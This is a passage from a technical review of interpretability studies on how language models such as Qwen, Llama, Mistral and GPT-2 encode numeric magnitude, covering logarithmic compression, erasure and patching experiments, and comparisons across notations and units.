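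Belrose and colleagues' results show why erasure experiments need controls. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, and they attribute the difference to damage to other useful information. LEACE may also do some of this damage, since in Pythia 160M it raised the error to 2.79, worse than the 2.66 from guessing each token by its overall frequency without using context.

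Applied to Qwen, the test could go as follows:

1. Erase each number's size, layer by layer, at every token from the first digit of the first number onwards. Start with the directions already found, and continue until a regression can no longer predict the size from any activation that later layers can read.
2. Repeat this with random directions, and with a direction for the last digit, scaling the edits so that they move the activations equally far.
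3. Ask the edited model to repeat each number, to check that it still has the digits.
4. Restore only the positions along the magnitude directions, and test the comparison again.

If Qwen compares numbers only by their magnitudes, step 1 should reduce its accuracy to about 50% for both near and distant pairs, while the controls should barely change it. Qwen should still be able to repeat the numbers, and step 4 should restore the comparison. This result would show that the directions are both necessary and sufficient, and compensation by later layers couldn't explain it.

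Other mechanisms would leave different errors. If Qwen can fall back on separate codes for the leading digits, it should still compare 12 and 61 correctly but might fail on 61 and 68. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this, so the experimenter would have to separately score pairs that share a leading digit. The reverse pattern, with 61 and 68 right and 12 and 61 wrong, would suggest that the supposed magnitude directions encode little more than the leading digit and that Qwen breaks ties in some other way.

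## Where the magnitude scale bends and flattens

Positions along a magnitude direction can depart from an evenly spaced scale in several ways, which affect comparison differently. Uneven spacing, such as compression, keeps all numbers in the right order but puts some neighboring numbers closer together than others. Flattening means the position, or the answer that depends on it, stops changing beyond some point. A break in order puts a larger number below a smaller one, so a threshold readout gets that pair wrong even without noise.

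Bending and flattening can each arise in the representation, where the numbers in a prompt have their positions, or in the readout, the later layers that turn those positions into an answer. They can also come from the experimenter's edit. For example, if pushing an activation further stops changing the answer, the positions of the numbers in the prompt may still be well spread out.

### Weber's law

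The idea of a compressed scale comes from psychology. Weber's law, from 1834, holds that the smallest difference people can detect between two stimuli is proportional to their size. Moyer and Landauer showed something similar for written digits in 1967, as Cacioli recounts in his paper on the law. People name the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart in value.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, reports that Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) found distance, size and ratio effects in language models' representations of numbers. In people, a distance effect means that numbers further apart are easier to compare, and a size effect means that smaller numbers are easier to compare when the distance is the same. Both effects follow if difficulty depends on the ratio of the two numbers.

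Such effects are harder to find in a model's answers. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 compared two numbers directly, its confidence in the right answer was too high for any distance effect to show.

### How compression and noise produce errors

Suppose a model places each number *n* at ln *n* plus a random error, and the errors for the two numbers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For *a* < *b*, the difference between the positions is ln(*b*/*a*) on average, with a standard deviation of σ√2. A threshold at zero fails when the error is larger than the gap and has the opposite sign:

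P(wrong) = Φ(−ln(*b*/*a*) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

If σ = 0.05, the gap of 0.182 between 10 and 12 is 2.58 standard deviations of the difference, so the comparison fails about 0.5% of the time. The gap between 90 and 92 is only 0.022, or 0.31 standard deviations, so that comparison fails about 38% of the time. The table also covers other pairs and an evenly spaced scale with the same noise and total length from 10 to 99.

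| Pair | Gap on the logarithmic scale | Errors, logarithmic scale | Errors, even scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.095 | 9% | 36% |
| 10 and 12 | 0.182 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 49 and 50 | 0.020 | 39% | 36% |
| 75 and 90 | 0.182 | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 90 and 92 | 0.022 | 38% | 23% |
| 98 and 99 | 0.010 | 44% | 36% |

On the logarithmic scale, the error rate depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, as in Weber's law, so 75 and 90 are as easy to compare as 10 and 12. To keep errors below 1%, the larger number has to exceed the smaller by about 18%, which means it must be at least 12 when the smaller is 10 and at least 95 when the smaller is 80.

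Compression mostly moves errors from small numbers to large ones. Over all 4,005 pairs of two-digit numbers, we would expect about 110 errors on the logarithmic scale and 75 on the even one. But if small numbers came up much more often than large ones, a model could make fewer errors overall with the logarithmic scale.

Noise of 0.05 means an error of about 5% of a number's size. The regressions in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* recovered numbers from activations with a relative error of about 2.3% in restricted synthetic text and 19% in scientific papers, so 5% is reasonable for an illustration. A model's own readout may be more precise.

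### Evidence for logarithmic spacing

In the Qwen study, Hindupur and colleagues measured spacing along directions that affect comparisons. They fitted a curve of the form *p* log *y* + *q* to the positions of first numbers along *u*, the direction that controls the comparison, at layers 3, 7 and 13. They did the same for three-digit numbers along *u* and along *v*₂, the second number's direction. They don't state how well the curves fit or whether straight lines would fit worse. This matters because a straight line accounts for about 93% of the variance of a logarithmic curve between 10 and 99, so it is hard to tell a logarithmic scale from a mildly curved one using two-digit numbers alone.

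In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of numbers, in groups around successive powers of ten. They put each number into a prompt of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", with numbers in place of the letters. At the final equals sign, the model has to repeat the last number. They kept the prompts where it did so and projected the activations at that equals sign onto one dimension.

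They measured the spacing with an index, the factor by which the step between neighbouring groups grows each time the numbers become ten times larger. On a logarithmic scale, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the steps are equal and the index is 1. On an evenly spaced scale, the steps are 90, 900 and 9,000, so the index is 10. They calculated the index along the direction of greatest variance, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and along one found by partial least squares (PLS), which they fitted to the numbers themselves.

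| Model | Rank correlation with the numbers, PCA | Spacing index, PCA | Spacing index, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing is roughly logarithmic or more compressed. With PLS, it is less compressed in every model, and Mistral's index (standard deviation 8.28) is above 10, the value for an evenly spaced scale. The two methods also used different layers.

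AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes may miss the compression. Another reading is that the numbers have no single spacing. Activations vary in many dimensions, and a direction that mixes a compressed dimension with a more evenly spaced one can have almost any spacing between the two. PLS tends to find directions along which the largest numbers stand out, because those numbers contribute most to the covariance. Comparison depends on the spacing along the direction the model reads, which this experiment didn't identify.

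Larger groups also contain longer numbers, so the order could reflect length. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings showed almost no order (a rank correlation of 0.11), but in Mistral and Pythia the correlation was 0.89. In those two models, length alone might account for much of the apparent number line.

### Distances between whole activations

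To measure spacing without choosing a direction, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number [N] is a quantity", averaged each number's activations over the sentences, and calculated the distance between every pair of averages. He then tested whether these distances followed the differences between the numbers themselves, their logarithms, or their powers *n*^β. The spacing is even when β is 1 and nearly logarithmic when β is close to 0.

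Logarithmic spacing fitted the distances better than even spacing at all 16 layers in the later half of both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. The best-fitting power was about 0.01. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added after registering his plan, but the fit was weaker, explaining up to 54% of the variance in the middle of the range of layers he examined.

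These distances describe the whole activation, but a comparison may depend on only a small part of it. Suppose each number has two coordinates, *n*/100 and 10 ln *n*. The second is so much larger that the distances are almost purely logarithmic, but a model that used only the first would compare numbers on an even scale. The sample also provides little detail about two-digit numbers, since only ten of the 26 numbers have two digits and no two of those are less than 5 apart.

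Cacioli's edits give another reason for caution, because they suggest that the clearest logarithmic spacing may appear after the model has already made the comparison. Their effects were clearest in Llama at layer 5 (2.8 percentage points), where the logarithmic pattern was modest, and small at layer 23 (the paper gives both 0.1 and 1.1 points), where the pattern was strongest. In Mistral, the average shift was 1.1 points at layer 13 and 0.1 at layer 22. The timing in Qwen also suggests that the comparison may come first.

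The edits also don't test the spacing. To test it, an experimenter would have to apply the same small push to numbers near 10 and numbers near 90, and measure how far each push shifts the point where the answer changes. On a logarithmic scale, that point should shift about nine times as far near 90 as near 10.

### Why the spacing might be logarithmic

Cacioli's explanation is efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited precision should represent more frequent values more precisely. If the frequency of a number *n* in text is proportional to 1/*n*, the most informative scale is logarithmic. He counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency falls roughly as *n*^(−0.77).

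This supports some compression, but less than was measured. In the simplest version of the theory, the distance between neighbouring numbers is proportional to their frequency. Adding up those distances gives a scale of *n*^0.23, while the measured power is 0.01. Cacioli considers the observed frequencies close enough to predict an approximately logarithmic scale. He suggests that the models may compress numbers further because the same activations must also represent everything else. He acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since he didn't train models on text with different number frequencies.

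Before instruction tuning, Llama-3-8B had equally strong logarithmic spacing but scored 50% on the comparison questions, no better than guessing. The spacing therefore seems to come from ordinary training on text and not to depend on whether the model can follow an instruction to compare.

### Extra gaps where numbers gain a digit

A smooth logarithmic curve also misses a jump where numbers gain a digit. In his paper on categorical perception, Cacioli examined numbers on either side of 10 and 100 in six models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He compared a logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed extra distance whenever two numbers have different digit counts, and the one with the extra distance fitted better at every layer in his main analysis.

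The effect was much larger at 100 than at 10. In Qwen, the highest correlation with the measured distances rose from 0.24 to 0.40 for numbers between 70 and 130, but only from 0.79 to 0.83 for numbers between 4 and 20. Adding a similar boundary at 150, where nothing about the written form changes, made almost no difference.

The change in written form from one digit to two seems to be enough to produce the gap, even when the number of tokens stays the same. Most of these models use more tokens for longer numbers, but Llama 3 has a single token for 9 and a single token for 10, and it shows the gap too.

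Extra distance between 99 and 100 keeps the numbers in order and would make those two easier to compare. But jumps at 10 and 100 make a curve fitted from 1 to 1,000 look more logarithmic than the scale is between them. In his earlier paper, Cacioli estimated that digit count explains 8% to 15% of the variation in distances and the logarithm explains 55% to 63%, so the jumps can't account for most of the compression over the full range. The scale from 10 to 99, where Qwen makes its two-digit comparisons, could still be more even than the overall fit suggests.

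### What Qwen's perfect score implies

Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made no mistakes on the 8,010 ordered pairs of distinct two-digit numbers. A model that compared numbers on a logarithmic scale with a noise level of 0.05 would make about 220. Even with noise of 0.005, or half a percent of a number's size, it would make about three mistakes on average and have only about a 4% chance of a perfect score.

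That is weaker evidence against a noisy logarithmic scale than it seems, because the prompts contain almost no source of noise. Qwen's computation is deterministic, so its activations vary only when the text varies, and these prompts differ only in the two numbers. The activation at the first number depends only on the text up to that point, so it is the same in every prompt with that first number. A compressed scale can still separate 98 from 99 in every such prompt if it keeps the numbers in order and later neurons are sensitive enough to a small gap. The neurons that compare numbers over part of the range could provide this sensitivity, because a neuron for the largest numbers can respond more steeply than one for small numbers.

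The first number's place on the scale does vary once Qwen has copied the number to the second number's token position. Hindupur and colleagues report that the average for each first number explains 87% of the variance along *v*₁, the direction that holds the first number there. The remaining 13% must come from the second number. On an evenly spaced scale, that 13% would typically shift the first number by about ten numbers. If the shift were random and the second number's place on the scale were exact, Qwen would get about 8% of pairs wrong.

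Since Qwen gets none wrong, the displacement can't act as random noise in a single threshold test. It may vary regularly with the second number, in which case different weights on the two positions could correct for it. Or Qwen may compare close pairs using information outside the two positions, such as the digits.

The perfect score is better evidence about whether the scale keeps numbers in order. The test included all 89 pairs of neighbours, from 10 and 11 to 98 and 99, in both orders. If Qwen used only a threshold on the difference between two positions, a flat stretch or a reversed pair anywhere on the scale would have caused a mistake. Either the scale has no such defects or something else compensates for them.

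One could test for compression in Qwen's answers by placing the same pairs in many different sentences, so that the surrounding text disturbs the numbers' positions on the magnitude scale. If Qwen reads a noisy compressed scale, mistakes should appear first for large neighbours such as 98 and 99. If it relies on digits for close pairs, mistakes should depend much more on which digits differ than on the size of the numbers. Levy and Geva's results for Llama 3 8B are a reason not to expect the first pattern, since the model made more mistakes on numbers that differ in the hundreds digit than on numbers that differ only in the units.

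Qwen makes some mistakes when comparing three numbers. Hindupur and colleagues drew 1,400 sets of four numbers for this task and built several prompts from each. Qwen solved every version for 1,341 sets. The numbers within a set were always more than 10 apart, so closeness is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The three scales in this task are only "nearly monotonic", so they may have small breaks in order, but nobody has connected those breaks to the mistakes.

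### Accuracy at different ratios

Cacioli tested the effect of ratio directly with his harder prompts, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". He summarized each model's answers with a Weber fraction, the relative difference between two numbers at which the model reaches a set level of accuracy. The fraction was 0.18 for Qwen, 0.20 for the Llama model and 0.53 for Mistral. The first two are within the range reported for people (0.10 to 0.25). The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen and 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama.

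A single noise level doesn't explain Llama's answers well. When one quantity was 1.05 times the other, Llama's accuracy was 75.2%, almost exactly what a noise level of 0.05 predicts. At a ratio of 3, the same noise would cause practically no errors, but accuracy was only 89.2%. More than a tenth of the answers at that ratio were therefore wrong for some other reason, perhaps because the model misread an expression or failed to follow the question.

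On questions with ordinary digits, Qwen and Llama each scored 99.9%. Mistral scored 50.0% because it kept choosing the same answer position, but it reached 99.4% on the digit prompts in Cacioli's causal test. Since accuracy can change this much with the prompt, it can't be a direct measure of the internal scale.

### Karl Popper's birth year

The clearest flattening and reversals come from edits to recalled facts. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B when Karl Popper was born (the correct answer is 1902) and shifted the activation along each of six PLS components for birth year. Their edits ranged from −1 to 1.

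| Edit size | Answer, first component | Answer, fifth component |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

As edits along the first component get larger, the model's answer for the person's birth year rises in steps and stops at 1941. In the other direction, it drops to 1619, jumps back to 1888 and then falls to 1815. An edit along the fifth component moves the answer for the same person to 2012, so the model's scale for birth years extends past 1941. The limit at 1941 comes from the first component or from how later layers respond to it.

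We would expect plateaus even if the scale were perfectly even and the readout linear. The model gives the answer with the highest logit, so its answer changes only when another logit overtakes that one. Suppose, for simplicity, that each year is a single token and the edit size is *α*. If the logits are 3 for 1902, 1 + 8*α* for 1932 and −1.4 + 12*α* for 1941, the answer is 1902 until *α* reaches 0.25, then 1932 until 0.6, and 1941 after that. A year that starts with a low logit, perhaps because it is rare in text, may never appear. The last plateau continues without limit because no other logit rises faster.

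A linear readout can't explain the jump back from 1619. Llama 2 writes years one digit at a time, and all its answers for negative edits begin with 1. The second digit is 8 for edits from −0.1 to −0.3, 6 from −0.4 to −0.7, and 8 again from −0.8 onward. If each digit's logit changed linearly with the edit, the logits for 8 and 6 could cross only once, so the second digit could not return to 8. The response to the edit must therefore be nonlinear somewhere after the edited activation.

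The model repeatedly rescales its activations, which may be one source of nonlinearity and could also cause flattening. If an edit is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and equally long, the rescaled vector's component along the edit is 0.71 of its total length. This fraction rises to 0.89 for an edit twice as long and 0.95 for one three times as long. Lengthening the edit further changes the fraction little, while the person's other features keep shrinking.

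The edits may also be larger than they seem. Heinzerling and Inui kept each edit within the normal range along the component, but they added it to an activation that already had a position on that component, and they repeated it in five neighbouring layers. The total shift could therefore be several times the stated one. At the ends of the range, the model may be processing activations unlike those it produces for any real person.

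The reversal is therefore weak evidence of a break in the order of real people's birth years. Stronger evidence would be people born later whose normal activations lie below those of people born earlier. Flattening is harder to dismiss as an effect of extreme edits. When Emneby and colleagues swapped in the positions of real people, answers still missed the new decade by 2.5 decades on average, so the readout or the rest of the activation also kept the answers from shifting fully.

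### Zittau's population

The jumps are larger for Zittau, a town in Germany. Without an edit, Llama 2 13B gives its population as 40,000. The smallest push upwards, 0.1, changes the answer to 10 million, the next changes it to 1.3 billion, and from 0.5 onwards the answer is 7.5 billion. The largest push downwards only reduces the answer from 40,000 to 12,000.

These steps are still uneven on a logarithmic scale. The first step up multiplies the answer by 250 and the second by 130, while ten steps down divide it by about 3.3. The rank correlation between edit size and answer is nevertheless 0.98, because the answers are almost always in the right order.

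Heinzerling and Inui point to two possible explanations for the jump: tokenization, and numerals that are probably common in the training text, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion the population of the world. The answer also switches from digits to a word such as "million", so a small change at that point can multiply the number by a thousand. If these explanations are right, the jump occurs in the readout. Heinzerling and Inui also take the pattern as a sign that the activation space is not linear in this direction.

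The direction may be partly responsible. The sample contains towns such as Plön, with about 9,000 inhabitants, and regions such as the Indian state of Tripura, with 3.7 million. A direction that predicts population in this sample could partly encode the kind of place. Pushing Zittau along it might then make the model treat the town more like a country, which could have a population of 1.3 billion. Comparing the positions of unedited towns, regions and countries along the direction would show whether the scale has a gap between them.

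### The years 02 to 09 in GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues found a separate cluster for 02 to 09 in GPT-2's unedited representations. Unlike the gaps that Cacioli found at 10, this separation can't come from a change in length, because 09 and 10 both have two digits and each is a single token in GPT-2. The leading zero is a more likely cause, since tokens such as 07 often appear in dates, times and codes, and much less often as ordinary quantities.

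Whether a separate cluster breaks the order depends on where it lies along the direction that later layers read. If it lies below 10, it only adds a gap. If it lies among the 40s, a threshold readout would treat a war that began in 1705 like one from the 1740s. The start years are in order by the time they reach MLP 8, so the attention heads seem to correct most of the irregularity.

Any remaining error would be hard to detect with the main score for the year-span task. If GPT-2 treated 05 as 45, it would favour years after 45, all of which are also after 05. The score would hardly suffer, and only cutoff sharpness, measured separately for the start years 02 to 09, would reveal the mistake. (The lower probability of much later years is a separate effect of typical durations.)

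The cluster also affects the patching experiments, because their replacement year, 01, begins with a zero too and probably belongs with 02 to 09. Replacing 32 with 01 would then change both the year's size and its cluster, and some of the neurons ranked as important may respond mainly to the change of cluster. Repeating the patches with a year such as 12 would keep the replacement early in the century without adding a leading zero.

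## Whether one direction serves every notation, unit and question

A model that compares 32 with 60 along a magnitude direction might use the same direction for prices, lengths and numbers such as 5.7 × 10², or a separate one for each. In the maximum task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents the first and second numbers along nearly perpendicular directions, so it does not use a single direction for every number in every position. Numbers in the same position could still share a direction, whatever they measure and however they are written.

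Sharing a direction is different from sharing components. Two kinds of number share a direction if an experimenter can patch the projection onto it from a prompt about one into a prompt about the other and change the answer as predicted. They share components if the same attention heads and MLP blocks process both. An attention head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions, so one head could copy years along one direction and prices along another. Conversely, two heads active in different kinds of sentence could copy numbers along the same direction.

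### GPT-2 on prices, number series and dates BC

Hanna and colleagues tested whether their circuit for the year-span task also handles other prompts. As before, they gave the real number only to the circuit and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. The table uses 32 as the example.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 favours | Behaviour preserved by the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Later years | 98.8% |
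| A luxury item's price ranges from 1732 dollars to 17... | Higher prices | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Higher numbers | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 itself, wrongly | GPT-2 uses other components |

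The circuit preserves 89% of GPT-2's performance on the prompts used to find it, and a larger share on the "started ... ended" prompts. On the number series it preserves 67.8%, which Hanna and colleagues raised to 90.3% by adding MLP 7 and two more attention heads.

These tests are good evidence for shared components but weak evidence for a shared direction, because they change the sentence around the number while keeping the number in almost the same form. A price of 1732 dollars contains the same tokens, 17 and 32, as the year 1732. If GPT-2 had memorised which two-digit tokens are greater than 32, it could use that knowledge for both prices and years.

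A war that began in 732 BC ended in a year with a lower number, but GPT-2 runs its usual circuit on such dates and favours higher numbers. Its answers improved when Hanna and colleagues disrupted that circuit. A model with a general number line could keep the numbers in the same positions and reverse the readout, which GPT-2 doesn't do.

GPT-2 also fails to use the circuit where it would help. Any number above 32 would correctly complete "1732 is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 repeats 32. In a descending series such as "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16", it spreads its predictions about evenly on both sides of 32, again using components outside the circuit.

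Another test used series of random four-digit numbers, where neither a higher nor a lower number is a better continuation. After a short series, GPT-2 mostly predicted numbers above the last one. The share of lower numbers rose gradually with the length of the series and reached half at 20 numbers. The year-span circuit also produces this preference for higher numbers. It therefore seems to implement something like a default to "continue with a higher number", which GPT-2 applies in many texts, rather than a comparison that GPT-2 can use for whatever the text asks.

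### Two notations on one line

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* provides a stronger test of a shared direction, because the same number can look very different in ordinary and scientific notation. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They built 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation.

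In Mistral 7B, one regression for a number's logarithm, trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, had an *R*² above 0.998. Regressions trained on only one notation did much worse on the other. The *R*² was 0.56 when training on decimals and testing on scientific notation, and 0.34 the other way round. The high *R*² from training on both therefore does not establish that 570 and 5.7 × 10² share a position on a single number line.

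A made-up example with two coordinates shows how both results can hold. Suppose the first coordinate stores the logarithm of an ordinary numeral and the second stores the logarithm of a numeral in scientific notation.

| Numeral | Activation | First coordinate only | Sum of both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 × 10² | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 × 10³ | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

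Suppose a model stores the magnitude of ordinary numerals along one direction and the magnitude of numbers in scientific notation along another, with each coordinate constant for the other notation. A regression trained only on ordinary numerals could use the first coordinate alone, and would then give the same prediction for every number in scientific notation. A regression trained on both notations would add the coordinates and fit perfectly. One direction can therefore fit both notations even when the model has two separate directions. Whether the model treats them as one depends on whether its later layers also add the coordinates.

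The poor transfer doesn't prove that the directions are separate, though. Yuchi and colleagues note that training on one notation leaves the regression underdetermined, so it may rely on cues that exist only in that notation. For ordinary numerals, length is an obvious candidate. If numbers are spread evenly within each length from two to nine digits, digit count alone explains about 99% of the variance in their logarithms. In scientific notation, the exponent carries that information instead. The regressions' errors were so small that they must also use finer detail, but much of a high *R*² could come from these cues.

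Numbers in real text fit a single line much less well. On numbers from scientific papers, the best regression for Mistral had an *R*² of 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a paper may lie in different subspaces, in which case one direction would not capture them all. A patching experiment could test this by moving the projection from 5.7 × 10² into a question about ordinary numerals, but they did not run one.

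### A comparison the model holds but doesn't report

All the models that Yuchi and colleagues tested compared two numbers in the same notation without error. When the notations differed, the open models did little better than guessing. Yet a linear classifier, trained on the activation at the last token of the prompt, predicted which number was larger over 90% of the time. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the models' own answers, before and after two kinds of additional training.

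| Model | Classifier | Model's answer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
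| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The simplest reading is that the activations contain a usable magnitude direction and the model fails to read it.

But the classifier's accuracy overstates how much of the comparison the models have done. If the last token holds the two logarithms along separate directions, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other itself, even if the model hasn't compared them. In the four models where the classifier did much better on close numbers, it also beat a regression trained to predict the logarithm of their ratio. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those four models do compare the numbers internally.

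The prompts also differed. The classifier read activations from each question alone, while the models answered after seeing one solved example, which misled some of them. Llama 2 always chose the position, first or second, that had held the right answer in the example. Its 50.8% accuracy therefore reflects a failure to attempt the comparison as much as a failure to read an internal number line. Every model improved when given up to five examples, but the smaller ones were still close to chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other.

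Larger models also do better. GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly after seeing one example, and it erred most often when the numbers were close. Yuchi and colleagues couldn't examine its activations, so they don't know whether it encodes the two notations differently.

Timing may explain part of the gap. For scientific notation, the best regressions came from layers near the end of the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two-digit numbers in layers 14 and 15 of 28. If other models also compare numbers about halfway through, a position that becomes clear only near the end comes too late to affect the comparison. Consistent with this, models with better probes in their first three layers also gave better answers. But this correlation comes from only seven models, and stronger models might have better early probes for reasons unrelated to comparison.

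Fine-tuning provides some causal evidence. Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on 8,000 of the comparison problems, adjusting only two matrices in each attention layer, which affect which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, even though the MLP weights did not change. This suggests that much of the models' difficulty was in moving the right information to the token positions where it was needed, although the adjusted heads could also have learned a new encoding.

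They then trained the models again with an additional objective:

*L* = *L*_answer + 0.02 × *L*_classifier.

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises activations from which the classifier can't tell which number is larger. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, 3.22 percentage points above ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's abstract describes the 3.22 points as a gain over the base models, but the base models scored far lower. The gain was over 11 points for the distilled Qwen model, while the changes for the two Llama models without DeepSeek distillation were small enough to be chance on 1,600 test questions.

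An objective that made the outcome of the comparison clearer helped, but one that rewarded accurate predictions of each number's logarithm didn't. Yuchi and colleagues think the second objective didn't help because the regressions were already nearly perfect on these prompts. If so, the problem was in the steps after the encoding, as we would expect if a model has a good magnitude direction but doesn't use it to answer this question. The experiment doesn't show which direction the fine-tuned models use.

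### Lengths and masses in different units

Units add a step that notation doesn't, because the same numeral can stand for very different sizes in different units. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m on one line, a model would have to combine each numeral with its unit and put both lengths on a common scale. Sasaki and colleagues tested this with metric and imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of the two systems, using numerals from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

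They measured how hard each comparison is by a margin on a logarithmic scale. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numerals and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the sizes of the units, the margin is

log₁₀ *r*₁ − log₁₀ *r*₂ + log₁₀ *s*₁ − log₁₀ *s*₂.

In base-10 logarithms, the difference between 110 cm and 1.2 m is 1.96 from the numerals plus −2 from the units. The sum, called the margin, is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons by margin. All seven models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. Comparisons between a metric and an imperial unit were harder than those within one system.

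A noisy common scale would produce errors near a margin of zero, so these errors alone can't distinguish a common scale from separate comparisons of numerals and units. The bias in the errors is more informative. When the margin is near zero and the units differ, the quantity with the larger numeral has the smaller unit. The signs of the numeral and unit differences are therefore almost useless for predicting which quantity is larger. Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences in this region nevertheless followed those signs closely, so it was applying something like a fixed rule based on them.

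Qwen must use the sizes of the differences between numerals and between units, not only their signs. Comparing 9,000 cm with 1.2 m gives the same signs as comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, but 9,000 cm is longer than 1.2 m and 110 cm is shorter. A rule that used only the signs would get one of these comparisons wrong, while Qwen is accurate for pairs as far apart as 90 m and 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues' better-fitting models account for size by adding several thresholds on each difference, such as whether one numeral is more than ten or a hundred times the other.

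A common scale with a consistent error could produce a similar preference. If a model gave units only 0.9 of their proper weight, it would place 110 cm at 2.04 − 1.8 = 0.24 and 1.2 m at 0.08, and wrongly choose 110 cm. Near the boundary, all its mistakes would favour the larger numeral, and a steep threshold would make the preference look like a response to signs. The linear models that Sasaki and colleagues fitted to Qwen's preferences can't represent a steep threshold on a continuous difference, and the researchers acknowledge that such models may miss nonlinear interactions.

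If a mis-scaled common line explains the errors, their range should widen as the units move further apart. With a weight of 0.9, comparisons between centimetres and metres would go wrong up to a ratio of about 1.6, and those between millimetres and kilometres up to about 4.

The interventions are better evidence against early conversion. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the numeral and unit differences separately at layer 16, Qwen's answer matched the sum of the two in about 94% of cases. If Qwen had already merged each numeral with its unit, there would be no separate numeral difference to replace. The common-scale alternative predicted the answers less accurately, though still better than chance.

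The margin on the common scale is also present in Qwen's activations. A partial least squares regression on the layer 18 activations at the last token of the second unit predicted this margin well, and much better than it predicted the plain difference in metres. But the regression itself could be adding the numeral difference and the unit difference. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

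The same account did best for all five combinations of units and for the other models tested. This suggests that the models use a similar strategy for lengths and masses, though not necessarily the same subspace. An experimenter could test whether the subspace is shared by training the one for the numeral difference on lengths, then using it to swap numerals in questions about masses.

Models that reason in writing can convert quantities to a common unit before comparing them. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote out the first length as 45.97 mm and then compared the two values in millimetres. For a pair with very different sizes, it also relied on a rough judgement that one was tiny. Once the model has written both values in the same unit, the internal comparison may need only a direction for plain numerals.

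Sasaki and colleagues also tested questions about which quantity was smaller. Accuracy fell near the boundary in the same way, but tended to be somewhat higher on questions about the larger quantity. They intervened only on questions about the larger quantity, so we don't yet know whether a model answers "smaller" by reading the same subspaces in reverse.

### Edits that spill over to other properties

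If a model had a single direction for small and large, an edit meant to make someone's birth year later should also raise answers about other quantities. Heinzerling and Inui tested for such side effects by pushing activations along the direction found for one property and asking the model about a different property. As before, they scored the edits by rank correlation, averaged over 100 people or places per property.

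| Model | Correlation for the intended property | Correlation for other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

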